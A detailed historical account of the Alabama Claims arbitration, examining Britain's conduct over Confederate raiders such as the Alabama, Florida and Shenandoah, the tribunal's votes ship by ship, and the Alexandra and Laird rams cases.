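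On 31 July, Russell gave Adams a reason for the delay. *English Neutrality* reports him as saying that the Queen's Advocate, Sir John Harding, had suddenly fallen ill and that the government had been obliged to turn to others. Harding, the third law officer, never recovered. Later accounts often add that the papers lay unread at his house, but in its case at Geneva Britain stated only that his illness had caused some delay.

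Harding's illness is a poor excuse for the government's delay. Atherton and Palmer had answered the first reference in five days, and Harding signed neither report. The printed correspondence includes no reminder from the Foreign Office about the papers it had marked as immediate. When Russell finally replied to Adams in writing, on 22 September, he did not mention Harding and blamed the time needed to collect evidence. That does not explain the delay after 23 July, by which time the law officers had almost all the evidence.

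Meanwhile, the instruction to Edwards not to act remained in force. The commissioners or ministers could have told him to seize the ship while the law officers considered the case, and the government could have promised to pay any damages. At Geneva, in an argument printed in The Gazette, American counsel noted that Britain's own side defended action by ministers on their own responsibility as legal and constitutional. They argued that the government had therefore failed in diligence by not taking such action over the Alabama. The ship had cost about $255,000, so the damages for wrongly holding her for a few weeks would have been small compared with the losses she could cause.

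### The trial trip

The ship left the dock on the evening of Monday 28 July and anchored in the river. Between ten and eleven the next morning she steamed out to sea, apparently on a trial trip. Guests went with her for the first few miles and came back on a tug, the Hercules. Nobody had registered her as a British ship or applied for the usual customs clearance to leave port. Dudley's solicitors had written on the 28th to warn the customs commissioners that she would probably sail the next day, but the letter reached London only on the 29th.

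Atherton and Palmer signed their report on the same day. They thought the sailors' evidence and the ship's structure together made it "reasonably clear" that she was meant for war against the United States. They rejected the narrow reading of section 7 because it would make the Act useless. They recommended seizing her "without loss of time" and letting the owners prove an innocent purpose afterwards. The Public Record Office copy, *Law Officers to Foreign Office*, has the same date and advice.

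The customs lawyers and the law officers disagreed mainly about how much proof an official needed before seizing a ship. O'Dowd wanted enough evidence to support a prosecution, while Atherton and Palmer wanted a reasonably clear case and would leave the rest to a court. The law officers' standard was closer to the treaty's later test of "reasonable ground to believe".

At Geneva, Cockburn asked William Evarts, one of the American counsel, whether officials without a warrant could have fired on a ship that they knew was escaping from the Mersey. Evarts said that they could, after hailing her in the usual way (The Gazette). Cockburn was assuming that officials knew she was escaping, but on the morning of 29 July Edwards still had orders not to interfere.

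The ship anchored that evening in Moelfra Roads, off Anglesey in North Wales, and stayed until three in the morning of Thursday 31 July. On the 30th Dudley told Edwards that she was off Point Lynas, on the same coast, and that the tug Hercules was at a landing stage on the Mersey, taking on men and equipment for her. He also reported, wrongly, that the ship had six guns hidden below. Morgan searched the tug and found no weapons, but some of the people on deck told him that they were joining the gunboat. The tug's master later swore that he put twenty-five to thirty men on board the gunboat that afternoon.

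By Russell's account, the government learned on 29 July both that the law officers advised seizure and that the ship had sailed. On 31 July the customs commissioners ordered officials at Liverpool and Cork to seize her, and on 1 August they sent the same order to Beaumaris and Holyhead, on Anglesey. The Beaumaris collector then arranged for an armed coastguard boat and searched the coast, but heard that she had been gone for more than a day. Fishermen who had offered to sell fish to the ship had been told to keep off.

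An order sent to Anglesey on the 29th or 30th might well have arrived in time. Under the Customs Consolidation Act of 1853, which The Gazette summarised, officers could seize a ship liable to forfeiture anywhere on land or water, so she did not have to be back in Liverpool. A few coastguards might not have been able to hold a ship with dozens of men on board, but she had no guns. This delay of two to three days is the clearest failure in the episode, because by then no legal doubt remained.

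The Americans also failed to catch the Alabama. Adams had brought the warship Tuscarora to Southampton early in July to intercept her. The Tuscarora's captain, Tunis Craven, left on the evening of the 29th, stopped at Queenstown in Ireland to wait for instructions, and then sailed into St George's Channel. Adams blamed him for losing whatever chance there was. The British case cited this failure as a defence, but it had no bearing on whether Britain should have kept the Alabama in port.

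### Negligence or connivance

Some Americans suspected that British officials had let the ship go on purpose. Customs officers had seen for a month that she was a warship and had accepted the builders' silence about her buyer. Morgan had let the Hercules leave with part of her crew. Russell's explanation in September differed from his July one. *English Neutrality* complained that the government had prosecuted nobody over the ship. It also said that she avoided Nassau, where orders to detain her were waiting, as if her captain knew what the cabinet intended.

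Still, officials who wanted to protect the ship had no need to consult the law officers, because the customs solicitors had already given them a legal reason to do nothing. The Foreign Office forwarded each set of papers within about a day, and the commissioners suggested seeking a higher legal opinion even though their own lawyers saw no case. After the ship had gone, the government sent orders to seize her, including to the Bahamas.

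Accounts of a leak to the Confederates differ. Nobody had ordered a seizure by the morning of 29 July, so the version in which they learned that customs officers were going to board the ship that morning cannot be literally true. Bulloch later wrote that a private source had warned him on 26 July that it would not be safe to leave her in Liverpool another two days. The law officers had not yet reported, so a source in the government could have told him only that they were considering the case.

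Bulloch could also have learned of the danger without an official's help. Dudley had taken his witnesses to the Liverpool custom house, and Redden, who signed his statement on 24 July, was still in the crew when the ship sailed. A leak is possible but unproved. Even if there was one, it helped only because the ship was still free to leave a week after Passmore's statement reached London. The evidence for negligence is much stronger than the evidence for connivance, and the treaty did not require the arbitrators to find bad intent.

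### Guns and crew at Terceira

The ship sailed round the north of Ireland to Terceira, in the Portuguese Azores. Butcher told the Portuguese authorities and the British vice-consul that she was the Barcelona, bound from London to Nassau, and only wanted to take on coal in smooth water. The Agrippina, a sailing ship that had cleared from London for Demerara in South America, met her there with guns (six, according to Redden), powder and coal.

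The steamer Bahama followed from Liverpool, carrying Semmes, Bulloch and several dozen men. She had cleared for Nassau with nineteen cases, whose contents included two guns with their carriages and a hundred shot. The Portuguese ordered the ships away more than once, but the crews moved them around the island and finished the work. Redden's statements need some care because he gave two different dates for joining the ship, but customs records confirm the Bahama's cargo.

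On Sunday 24 August Semmes addressed the men, promised them prize money and said he would burn and sink American merchant ships. Those who agreed signed on for the Confederate navy, and the crew replaced the British flag with the Confederate one. Dozens refused and went home on the Bahama. About 84 men sailed with Semmes, many of them British. One of them, John Latham, arranged for his wife in Swansea to draw half his pay through a firm in Liverpool. *The Cruise of the Alabama*, the journal of a ship's officer named Fullam, published in 1863, confirmed that "No. 290" had been a Confederate warship from the start.

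Edwards's office worked out in early September where the Bahama's cargo had gone. The customs commissioners concluded that nobody had committed an offence under British law. Britain added in its case that no one had warned the government about the Bahama, and that it would have had no duty to stop her even if warned. Yet in a later letter, which the American side quoted at Geneva, British ministers complained that Confederate agents were using just this method to evade the law, buying a ship in one place and preparing her guns in another (Office of the Historian).

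### British ports and the end of the cruise

The Alabama first entered a British port on 20 January 1863, when she reached Port Royal, Jamaica, with more than a hundred prisoners from the Hatteras, a Union warship she had sunk off Texas. The lieutenant-governor let Semmes land them. Workmen repaired six shot holes, and the Alabama took on coal and provisions before leaving on the 25th. The British commodore reprimanded an officer on whose ship "Dixie's Land" had been played while the prisoners were still on board the Alabama. He reported that he would treat any Union warship as he had treated the Alabama, and two had taken on coal there in 1861.

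The Alabama reached the Cape Colony at the end of July 1863. The American consul asked the governor, Sir Philip Wodehouse, to seize her, but he answered that he had no instructions or authority to do so. She stayed in the colony's waters until 15 August, captured an American ship just outside the three-mile limit, and returned in September and again the following March. In December 1863 she coaled at Singapore.

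The law officers supported Wodehouse that October, saying that the authorities at the Cape had to treat the Alabama as a warship "whatever was her previous history". Robert Collier, one of the three who signed, had told the Americans in 1862 that the customs should detain her. His two positions are consistent, because she was an unarmed private vessel in 1862 and had a Confederate commission by 1863.

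Brazil, which had also recognised the Confederates as belligerents, went further than Britain. After the Alabama used a Brazilian island as a base for captures, the government approved the dismissal of the island's governor and barred the ship from Brazilian ports. A neutral could therefore refuse entry to a raider that had violated its neutrality without calling her a pirate or fighting her, and Britain could have done so after the Alabama escaped from Liverpool. Evarts argued at Geneva that if a colonial official did not know the ship's history, London was at fault for not telling him (The Gazette).

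By the usual modern count, the Alabama captured 65 merchant ships. The introduction to the award in Dipublico repeats a claim that she captured and destroyed seventy. That is too high for ships destroyed, because Semmes released some of his prizes and armed another, the Conrad, as a second raider called the Tuscaloosa.

The Alabama arrived at Cherbourg, France, on 11 June 1864, needing repairs. The Union warship Kearsarge waited outside the harbour, and on 19 June Semmes came out to fight. The Kearsarge sank the Alabama in about an hour. A British yacht, the Deerhound, rescued Semmes and some of his crew and took them to England. Adams wanted the yacht's owner to hand them over, but Russell replied that the owner had only done what humanity required.

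### The finding

Four arbitrators gave joint reasons for finding that Britain had failed to exercise due diligence over the Alabama, and Cockburn agreed with the result for his own reasons. All five held that Britain had broken the first and third rules by omission. The four relied on the ship's construction at Liverpool and her arming near Terceira from the Agrippina and the Bahama, which they said had left Britain for that purpose. They therefore treated the three voyages as one operation, although British officials had looked at each ship separately.

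They gave these grounds:

- Britain took no effective preventive measures in time, despite repeated warnings from American diplomats.
- The orders to detain the ship came too late for anyone to carry them out.
- The pursuit after her escape was so poor that it achieved nothing and could not excuse the earlier failure.
- British colonies admitted her several times, when officials should have taken action against her in any British port she entered.

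The last ground contradicts the law officers' advice of 1863. The arbitrators thought a commission the Confederacy granted after the breach of neutrality did not cure the breach. But they did not find that Britain had broken the second rule in the Alabama's case, so they did not treat her coaling and repairs in Jamaica, the Cape and Singapore as making British ports a naval base.

The arbitrators did not name the day by which Britain should have acted. The evidence best supports 22 or 23 July. Before then, officials had suspicions and hearsay, and they could argue that the statute required more. By the 23rd, they had sworn statements from three men who had worked on the ship, and the customs collector had told them that it could leave at any time.

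Cockburn refused to sign the award as a whole. The general part of *Sir Alexander Cockburn's dissenting opinion in the Alabama Claims Arbitration* states that a government should stop what people do openly but is not responsible for secret acts that escape detection despite proper diligence. The Alabama finally left Liverpool by a trick, but Lairds had built her in a yard that customs officers could enter at any time.

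## The Florida, the Shenandoah and the ships for which Britain was cleared

Adams first warned Russell about the Alabama in a note of 23 June 1862, which the State Department printed. In it he reminded Russell that he had protested earlier about the Oreto, a gunboat at Liverpool that became the Confederate raider Florida. The authorities there had answered that she had a different destination. Adams now had strong reason to believe that she had gone directly to Nassau, in the British Bahamas, to finish equipping as a warship. So while the Alabama was still in port, ministers had notice that the Liverpool customs officers had probably believed a false story about an earlier ship.

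### The Oreto at Liverpool

Bulloch contracted for the Oreto at Liverpool soon after he arrived there, and for the Alabama not long afterwards, according to the American argument held by the Office of the Historian. The people involved said the Italian government had ordered the Oreto, but the Italian consul at Liverpool said he knew nothing about her. According to *English Neutrality*, it was widely known in the town by February 1862 that she was meant for the Confederacy. The pamphlet is partisan, but Adams wrote to Russell with the same suspicion on 18 February, a month before she left.

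Customs officers spoke to the builders, who named a buyer in Palermo, and found no guns on board. Russell had the British minister at Turin ask the Italian government about the ship, and the Italian prime minister replied early in March that he knew nothing of her. She was built like a gunboat and had no known naval customer, but nobody in London followed this up. She sailed on 22 March. Her papers, as *The Laird Rams* quotes them, gave her destination as "Palermo, the Mediterranean, and Jamaica".

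The Americans had not given officials any sworn statement about the Florida like the one William Passmore made about the Alabama, so Britain had a better excuse for letting her go. Four of the arbitrators still found that Britain had failed to exercise due diligence at Liverpool. They thought the facts of the ship's construction and departure, together with repeated American warnings, should have led the authorities to take adequate measures.

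Adams, in his opinion as an arbitrator, attributed the failure to the government's idea of its duty. According to a commentary printed by Trans-Lex, he held that early in the war ministers thought it enough to investigate the evidence American agents brought them, and took no active measures of their own. He suspected that sympathy for the South had influenced the customs officers at Liverpool, but thought that Russell's conduct as a whole suggested more good will than hostility towards the United States.

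### Seizure and acquittal at Nassau

The Oreto reached Nassau on 28 April 1862. After the American consul complained, Commander Hickley of the Royal Navy inspected her, concluded that she was fitted as a warship, and seized her in June. The Crown prosecuted her in the colony's vice-admiralty court, which dealt with maritime cases, and on 2 August the judge, John Lees, released her. He considered only acts committed in the Bahamas and thought them insufficient to prove an offence under the Foreign Enlistment Act. No court in England had examined her construction at Liverpool, so no court ever tried the most important facts about her.

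After her release she took on men at Nassau, then went to Green Cay, a small island in the Bahamas, where the British schooner Prince Alfred delivered her guns. In mid-August, John Newland Maffitt of the Confederate navy took command and commissioned her as the Florida.

The acquittal was Britain's best argument. The colonial government had seized the ship, prosecuted her and obeyed its own court, and a government that respects its judges cannot overrule them. But the arbitrators held that the judgment did not relieve Britain of responsibility under international law. They gave no further reason in the award, but their reasoning can be inferred. The judge had decided whether the Crown had proved a breach of a British statute, not whether Britain had done enough to protect the United States, which was not a party to the case. The judgment also could not excuse officials at Liverpool for letting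 the ship leave in March, or colonial officials for letting her take on men and guns after her release.

Green Cay also helps explain why Britain broke the second rule in the Florida's case but not in the Alabama's. Confederate officers armed the Alabama in Portuguese waters, but the Florida received her guns in British waters and some of her men in a British port.

### Four months at Mobile

The Florida was short of men, and yellow fever had spread through the crew. On 4 September 1862 she ran past the Union blockade into Mobile, Alabama, and stayed there until January 1863. This gave Britain a second defence. It could argue that the Confederates had launched the cruise themselves if they had given her a new crew and sent her to sea from their own port, and that the earlier British failures therefore no longer mattered.

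At Geneva, Cockburn proposed that counsel should argue the legal effect of the ship's stay at Mobile, and the tribunal agreed. American counsel replied, in an argument printed in The Gazette, that the men who had brought her there must have remained with her because the port had no ships or trade to give them other work. This is plausible, but neither side had the crew's contracts, and the only list of the men came from later attempts to prosecute them at Liverpool.

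The arbitrators held that the Florida's entry into Mobile and her four months there could not extinguish responsibility that Britain had already incurred, so they did not need to settle who had joined the crew in port. This was sensible, because even with a new crew the ship would have had the same Liverpool-built hull and the guns from Green Cay. But it meant that a neutral's liability could last for the rest of a ship's career, even after she had visited a home port.

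### The Florida in colonial ports

After leaving Mobile, the Florida called at several British colonies. Count Sclopis, the tribunal's president, paid particular attention to the coal she took on there. The governor at Nassau let her load far more than he had allowed the Union warship Dakota. One workman who helped load it swore that it might have come to 180 tons, but Sclopis warned that the figure rested on this man's statement alone. She coaled again at Barbados about a month later, although the British rules of January 1862 normally required three months between coalings. When the American admiral Charles Wilkes complained, the governor of Barbados gave what Sclopis called an evasive answer.

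Sclopis treated the help the Florida received at Nassau, Bermuda and Barbados as equivalent to a base of naval operations, and he linked it to fourteen captures. This gave him a further ground for applying the second rule, besides the guns and men she obtained in August 1862. He was more forgiving about the salute that officials at Bermuda had returned, because it might have been one junior official's mistake. But he thought the home government had to answer to other states for its subordinates in the ordinary running of a colony.

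He ended with Russell's remark to Adams in March 1863 that the cabinet considered the law sufficient but could not always obtain legal evidence. Sclopis gave this great weight. If the law was sufficient, Britain could hardly blame its statute for the Florida's escape, and the remaining question was how hard officials had looked for evidence.

The vote on the Florida was four to one, with Cockburn dissenting. The Office of the Historian's *Index* to the American record of the arbitration notes his view that a government was not responsible for delay or errors of judgment. That view would excuse much of what happened at Liverpool and Nassau. The other four arbitrators considered the whole sequence, in which officials repeatedly missed chances to stop the ship. The Florida's career ended on 7 October 1864, when the Union warship Wachusett seized her in the Brazilian port of Bahia, in violation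 of Brazil's neutrality.

### From the Sea King to the Shenandoah

By 1864 Confederate agents could no longer expect to order an obvious warship in Britain without attracting attention, so they bought a merchant ship, the Sea King, a fast steamer built on the Clyde. It left London in October 1864 with ordinary papers. The steamer Laurel left Liverpool at almost the same time, carrying guns and Confederate officers, including James Waddell, who had received his orders there. The ships met at the Desertas, uninhabited islands near Madeira, where the crews moved the guns across and Waddell commissioned the Sea King as the Shenandoah.

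The method was close to the one Bulloch had used for the Alabama, but all five arbitrators found no failure by Britain up to this point. Viscount Itajubá, the Brazilian arbitrator, listed the departures from London and Liverpool, the meeting near Madeira and the transfer of guns and crew, and concluded that nobody could accuse the British government of neglecting its duty. The American case, held by the Office of the Historian, cited Waddell's orders as proof that the Confederates had treated British territory as their naval base throughout the war, but the American arbitrator still voted with the others.

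Two differences from the Alabama explain the result. The Sea King was a merchant ship when she left London, so British counsel argued that the duty to prevent departure did not apply to her. The Americans also gave no warning in time to stop her. Without one, officials in October 1864 would have had to guess that a trading steamer in one port and another steamer two hundred miles away were part of the same plan.

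### Recruiting at Melbourne

The Shenandoah reached Port Phillip, the bay on which Melbourne stands, on 25 January 1865. The governor of Victoria, Sir Charles Darling, allowed her to repair and take on supplies. In February the police learned that men from the port were joining her, which the Foreign Enlistment Act forbade. They went to the ship with a warrant, but Waddell refused to let them search her because she was a warship. Darling then stopped the repairs, and the police arrested four men as they left the ship. After Waddell gave his word that he had not enlisted anyone, the governor let the work resume.

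On the night of 17 February the American consul, William Blanchard, took a witness from one official to another to report that more men were about to go on board. None of the officials stopped the men. About forty joined that night, according to the figure British counsel used in The Gazette, and the ship sailed the next morning.

Britain had admitted the enlistments, so nobody at Geneva disputed them. On 19 August 1872, after Sclopis expressed doubts, the tribunal ordered a special argument on the enlistments. Sclopis then voted against Britain, along with Adams and the Swiss arbitrator, Jakob Stämpfli. The three found that the Melbourne authorities had been negligent and that Britain had broken the second and third rules. Itajubá and Cockburn disagreed.

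Itajubá accepted that the Shenandoah had increased her crew improperly but saw no proof that this was the government's fault. He blamed Waddell for breaking his word and noted that the port's shape made it unusually hard to watch. He also gave weight to Governor Darling's response. Once Darling learned the truth, he decided to refuse hospitality to Waddell and his officers in future and wrote to the other Australian authorities asking them to do the same.

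This is a serious defence, but it does not account for the last night. Officials already knew that men were trying to enlist, and they had arrested four of them. They had reason to doubt Waddell's word by the time Blanchard came to them, and a few police boats around the ship might have been enough. Refusing hospitality later did not reduce the crew she had taken from Melbourne. The majority's finding of negligence is reasonable, although the case is closer than the Florida's.

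British counsel made a stronger point in an argument printed in The Gazette, asking why the additional men should make Britain responsible for every later capture. One witness, Captain King, had reported that the ship arrived with seventy hands, too few to fight efficiently. Counsel answered that the Shenandoah was never meant to fight, and that she had begun her first cruise with no more men than remained on board after the desertions at Melbourne. She could therefore have continued to capture unarmed merchant ships without the recruits. They added that, on the American argument, France would have to pay for the captures the Florida made after renewing her crew in France.

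Counsel also objected that a belligerent that made no efficient effort to catch such a ship should not be able to claim the value of all her captures from a neutral. The tribunal nevertheless held Britain responsible for everything the Shenandoah did after leaving Melbourne. The arbitrators did not explain in the award how they connected forty recruits with each lost ship. This is the weakest part of the finding, because the second rule made the recruitment a breach but did not settle how much damage followed from it.

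The date mattered greatly to the American shipowners. By the usual count, the Shenandoah took nine ships before Melbourne and twenty-nine afterwards. Most of the later ones were whalers in the North Pacific and the Bering Sea, and Waddell burned many of them in June 1865, two months after the main Confederate army had surrendered. He stopped in early August, when he learned that the war was over. According to a letter to a representative of whaling owners, transcribed on FromThePage, most and perhaps all of their ships fell within the award because the Shenandoah had captured them after Melbourne.

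### The Georgia

Among the ships for which the tribunal cleared Britain, the Georgia most resembled the Alabama. Built at Dumbarton in Scotland, she left the Clyde at the beginning of April 1863 under the name Japan, and a small steamer from the English port of Newhaven brought her guns to her off the coast of France. Adams wrote to Russell about her on 8 April, after she had left.

All five arbitrators found no failure by Britain. British counsel had argued in The Gazette that the United States was asking the tribunal to assume, without evidence, that someone in Britain had specially adapted the ship for war. The late warning probably also helps explain the finding, because the Confederates had otherwise followed almost the same plan as before. An uncomfortable result of a duty of diligence is that an agent who kept his secret until the ship sailed could protect the neutral government from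 liability as well as the ship from seizure.

The Georgia returned to Liverpool in May 1864, and Adams, then the American minister, protested on the 9th against her use of the port. The Confederates then sold her there to a British shipowner. According to the U.S. Supreme Court, Adams had told Russell in March 1863 that British courts themselves treated wartime sales of belligerent warships to neutrals as invalid. A Union warship captured the Georgia off Portugal in August 1864, and the Supreme Court upheld the capture. At Geneva, Adams voted to clear Britain over the ship.

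### Ships converted in the South

The remaining ships the tribunal examined became raiders in Confederate ports. In the Office of the Historian's *The Sumter, the Nashville, the Retribution, the Tallahassee, and the Chickamauga*, American counsel acknowledged that these five differed from vessels that had left Britain to receive their guns and had done no other work before being armed.

Semmes had converted the Sumter at New Orleans. The Nashville was an American mail steamer that the Confederates seized at Charleston. British officials could not have stopped either conversion, so the American complaint concerned how British ports received the ships afterwards. The Sumter visited Trinidad and Gibraltar, and the Nashville visited Southampton and Bermuda. The five arbitrators agreed that Britain had broken no rule.

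The Tallahassee and the Chickamauga had a closer link to Britain because a London yard had built both. They traded through the blockade as the Atalanta and the Edith before the Confederates armed them at Wilmington, North Carolina, in 1864. Britain replied in the Office of the Historian's *The Clarence, Tacony, Archer, Tuscaloosa, Tallahassee, Chickamauga, and Retribution* that it knew little about their early history, and that the United States had not distinctly alleged any failure of duty over them. Selling a blockade-runner was lawful in Britain. The arbitrators again found unanimously for Britain.

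Itajubá cleared all six ships, including the Georgia, in a single sentence without giving reasons. The award does not explain the clearances either, although Adams wrote a separate opinion on each of the six and Stämpfli wrote on the Sumter and the Retribution, according to the Office of the Historian's index. Several of these raiders obtained coal or repairs in British ports, but none of the five arbitrators thought this made Britain liable for the Sumter, the Nashville, the Tallahassee or the Chickamauga. Sclopis gave the Florida's coal much more weight, but that ship had left Liverpool and armed in the Bahamas in breach of British neutrality before asking for coal. This fits the tribunal's general statement that coal supplies broke the second rule only in special circumstances.

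### The Retribution and the five excluded vessels

The tribunal divided over the Retribution, a Northern tug that the Confederates had seized in North Carolina and turned into a privateer. She captured American vessels near the Bahamas. Adams held Britain responsible for everything she did, and he thought that local officials in the Bahamas had sympathised with the Confederacy. Stämpfli held Britain responsible only for the loss of the Emily Fisher, an American merchant vessel whose captors had brought her into the islands. Sclopis, Itajubá and Cockburn found no failure by Britain.

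Britain had been less sure of its case on the Retribution than on the other Southern conversions. In its paper on these ships, it said that the United States had alleged no distinct failure, "with perhaps one exception". The Retribution fits that exception best, because the men who had seized her used British territory to dispose of a prize. Britain had no part in creating the raider, so the narrow vote concerned how a few colonial officials acted after a capture.

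The American list of claims also included losses from five other raiders: the Boston, the Music, the V. H. Joy, the Sallie and the Jefferson Davis. When Sclopis asked about them, the American agent, J. C. Bancroft Davis, said that he had no instructions beyond the lists he had already submitted. The arbitrators unanimously excluded all five for want of evidence. They never considered what British officials had done, so they did not clear Britain over these ships.

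### Why tenders followed their parent ships

In this dispute, a tender was a captured vessel that a raider armed and sent out to make more captures. The Alabama turned a captured American merchant ship into the tender Tuscaloosa. The Florida captured the brig Clarence in May 1863 and gave her to Lieutenant Charles Read. He captured the Tacony and moved into her, then did the same with the Archer. His small crew took about twenty vessels along the American coast before Union forces caught him in June.

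Nobody had built, armed or recruited for the tenders of the Alabama and the Florida in Britain, so the tenders themselves raised no question of failure by British officials. The United States argued that Britain was responsible for them only because they depended on those two ships. All five arbitrators accepted the principle and called the tenders accessories that "must necessarily follow the lot of their principals", in the text given by Dipublico. Sclopis compared them to detachments from an army.

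The comparison is persuasive because the men, weapons and orders all came from the parent ship. Otherwise, a raider could have moved a gun and twenty sailors into each prize and left the neutral responsible only for what the original ship did. The principle also protected Britain, which could not be liable for a tender if it was not liable for the parent ship. Cockburn therefore voted against Britain over the Alabama's tender, the Tuscaloosa, as he had over the Alabama itself, and for Britain over the Florida's three tenders.

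The table gives the findings for every vessel. In the column of votes, the first number counts the arbitrators who held Britain responsible.

| Vessel | Origin | Warning to Britain | Finding | Vote | Rules broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alabama | Built at Birkenhead, armed off Terceira | Five weeks before she sailed | Failure | 5–0 | First and third |
| Tuscaloosa | American merchant ship, tender to the Alabama | None needed; followed the Alabama | Failure | 5–0 | As for the Alabama |
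| Florida | Built at Liverpool, armed at Green Cay | A month before she sailed | Failure | 4–1 | First, second and third |
| Clarence, Tacony, Archer | American merchant vessels, tenders to the Florida | None needed; followed the Florida | Failure | 4–1 | As for the Florida |
| Shenandoah, before Melbourne | Merchant ship from London, armed near Madeira | None in time | No failure | 0–5 | None |
| Shenandoah, from Melbourne onwards | Same ship, with men enlisted in the port | Reports of recruiting before she sailed | Failure | 3–2 | Second and third |
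| Georgia | Built at Dumbarton, armed off France | About a week after she sailed | No failure | 0–5 | None |
| Sumter | Steamer converted at New Orleans | Complaints about visits to British ports | No failure | 0–5 | None |
| Nashville | Mail steamer seized at Charleston | Complaints about visits to British ports | No failure | 0–5 | None |
| Tallahassee, Chickamauga | London-built blockade-runners, armed at Wilmington | None before they were armed | No failure | 0–5 | None |
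| Retribution | Northern tug seized and converted in the South | None before her first captures | No failure | 2–3 | None |
| Sallie, Jefferson Davis, Music, Boston, V. H. Joy | Not examined | Not examined | Excluded for want of evidence | Unanimous | None |

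## The Alexandra and the Laird rams, which Britain stopped

Parliament did not change the Foreign Enlistment Act after the Alabama escaped, although Russell wanted it to. In December 1862, with the law officers' approval, he offered to amend the Act if the United States amended its own neutrality law at the same time. On 14 February 1863 he wrote to Lord Lyons, the British minister in Washington, that the cabinet had dropped the idea because it saw no way of improving the law. Ephraim Douglass Adams recounts both steps in *Great Britain and the American Civil War* (1925). Seven weeks after Russell wrote to Lyons, officials used the unamended Act to seize a warship at Liverpool, and in September ministers stopped two more at Birkenhead.

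### The seizure of the Alexandra

According to E. D. Adams, the Confederates wanted the Alexandra, a small steamer, as another commerce raider. Russell took up her case on 30 March 1863 and referred it to the law officers the next day. They approved a seizure on 4 April, and officials seized her on the 5th. The law officers had taken only two days longer over the Alabama, but the government then waited another two days before ordering her seizure.

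The Crown sued in the Court of Exchequer to have the Alexandra forfeited. Attorney-General v Sillem came to trial in June before a jury and Sir Frederick Pollock, the Lord Chief Baron, who headed the court. Officials had seized the ship before she was finished, so the Crown had to base its case on incomplete work. The law report, *Attorney General v Sillim and Others Claiming the "Alexandra"*, records evidence that the builders were making her fit to receive warlike equipment and that she was intended for a belligerent. The Crown contended that the work had gone far enough to leave no reasonable doubt about this purpose.

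Pollock told the jury that the builders had not broken the Act if they had only meant to fill an order for a ship and let the buyers use her as they chose. The Act would apply if the object had been to furnish, fit out, equip and arm her at Liverpool. The jury found for the owners. The Spectator pointed out that the jurors had to take the law from the judge, and that the owners were entitled to win on his view.

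### Why an unarmed hull was safe

Section 7 of the Act listed four verbs joined by "or", so on its face it was an offence to equip a ship without arming her. Pollock joined the verbs with "and", as the main American offence did, treating them as one process that ended with a ship ready to fight. On this reading the Crown had to show that somebody had carried out that process in British territory, or had planned to. It was not enough to prove that the ship was designed for war, that her buyer was a Confederate agent, and that he would arm her as soon as she left British waters. The Alabama would therefore have been safe from forfeiture even if a court had believed all of Passmore's oath, because Bulloch had sent her guns out in another ship.

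The verdict did not settle the meaning of the Act, since other judges of the Exchequer disagreed with Pollock. Baron Channell accepted that the Act did not prohibit building, but he thought that work on a ship's structure might count as equipping her. For example, the owner of a ship bound for the Arctic equips her by strengthening the frame against the ice. A jury could decide whether fixing a warship's bulwarks was part of the building or part of the equipment. The Spectator recommended this passage to the Lairds, who by then had two ironclad warships. On Channell's view, strengthening a deck to carry heavy guns could make a ship liable to seizure before she had any guns.

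### An appeal that never reached the question

The Attorney-General first tried to challenge Pollock's direction through a bill of exceptions, a written record of a judge's disputed rulings for a higher court to review. The two men could not agree on what the direction had meant, and Pollock refused to sign the bill. He suggested that the Crown ask the Court of Exchequer for a new trial instead. But this was a revenue case, in which the Crown had no right of appeal if the court refused. The judges therefore made rules creating that right the day before the Crown made its request.

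The court ruled on the request in January 1864 and split two to two. By custom the junior judge withdrew his opinion to avoid a deadlock, so the owners won. The Spectator's *The Judgment in the "Alexandra" Case* called the result a drawn battle, and noted that two of the three judges who were new to the question had favoured the Crown.

The Crown appealed to the Exchequer Chamber, which rejected the appeal by four to three because the lower court had no power to create a right of appeal. The House of Lords heard the case in March, and a Times report enclosed in *Mr. Adams to Mr. Seward* shows that the lawyers argued almost entirely about procedure. Cairns and Mellish, who had both advised that delivering an unarmed ship like the Alabama was lawful, appeared for the owners. Cairns said that no private litigant would have had the audacity to ask a court to make rules to rescue his own case.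 When he asked the Lords not to be swayed by regret that the merits would go undecided, the Lord Chancellor replied that they would judge the case as if only £20 were at stake.

The Crown lost again in April 1864, a year after the seizure, and neither higher court had said what "equip" meant. In December 1863 Russell had told Adams that until the courts had tried the Alexandra and the ironclads, "we could hardly be said to know what our law was". That fairly described the courts' position, but it was an awkward admission for a government because the Act was already forty-four years old.

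### Two ironclads for Monsieur Bravay

Bulloch had contracted with Laird Brothers for the ironclads by June 1862, while the Alabama was still at Birkenhead. Each was about 230 feet long, with armour four and a half inches thick. They became known as the Laird rams because each had an iron beak, about seven feet long, that would sit three feet under water. The beak was of little use in an ordinary sea battle but could sink the wooden ships blockading southern ports. An unarmoured raider such as the Alabama could hurt American trade but could not have opened a blockaded harbour.

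Americans feared that the rams would attack northern harbours. When one seemed about to leave, Adams warned John M. Forbes, in a letter reprinted as *Charles Francis Adams to John M Forbes*, that she could get through cannon fire unless the harbour was obstructed, and that the governor of Massachusetts should watch for her. Bulloch did dream of sending the ships up rivers to extort money from northern cities, but Captain Page, the officer chosen to command them, said in 1898 that he had planned only to break the blockade.

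In the spring of 1863 the Union navy had already sent Forbes and another businessman, William Aspinwall, to England with money to buy the rams. They soon saw that an offer would undercut Adams, who was telling Russell that nobody had the right to sell such ships to a belligerent. Forbes advised against making one in April and helped to pay for more evidence instead.

The Confederates concealed their ownership of the rams well. Rumours in Liverpool named the buyer as France and, when that proved false, as the viceroy of Egypt. A later rumour held that some French merchants owned the ships and might sell them to Egypt. Behind this last rumour was a real contract, in which Bulloch had sold the rams to a Monsieur Bravay of Paris on condition that he sell them back after delivery. If an official asked Lairds who owned the rams, the firm could therefore truthfully name Bravay without revealing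 the Confederate interest.

Adams began sending Russell sworn statements about the rams on 11 July 1863 and sent more on 14 August. The law officers found in them "no evidence capable of being presented to a court of justice". The difficulty differed from the one in the Alexandra case. The rams were clearly warships, but the Crown could not prove for whom Lairds had built them, and even with proof it would have had to overcome Pollock's ruling.

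### The first days of September

On 1 September Russell wrote to Adams that the government had legal advice that it could not interfere with the ships in any way. According to *The Laird Rams*, E. D. Adams's chapter on the affair, Russell gave directions the same day for steps towards detaining them. On the 3rd he ordered officials to stop them and told Palmerston, the prime minister, to call a cabinet if he objected, which Palmerston did not do.

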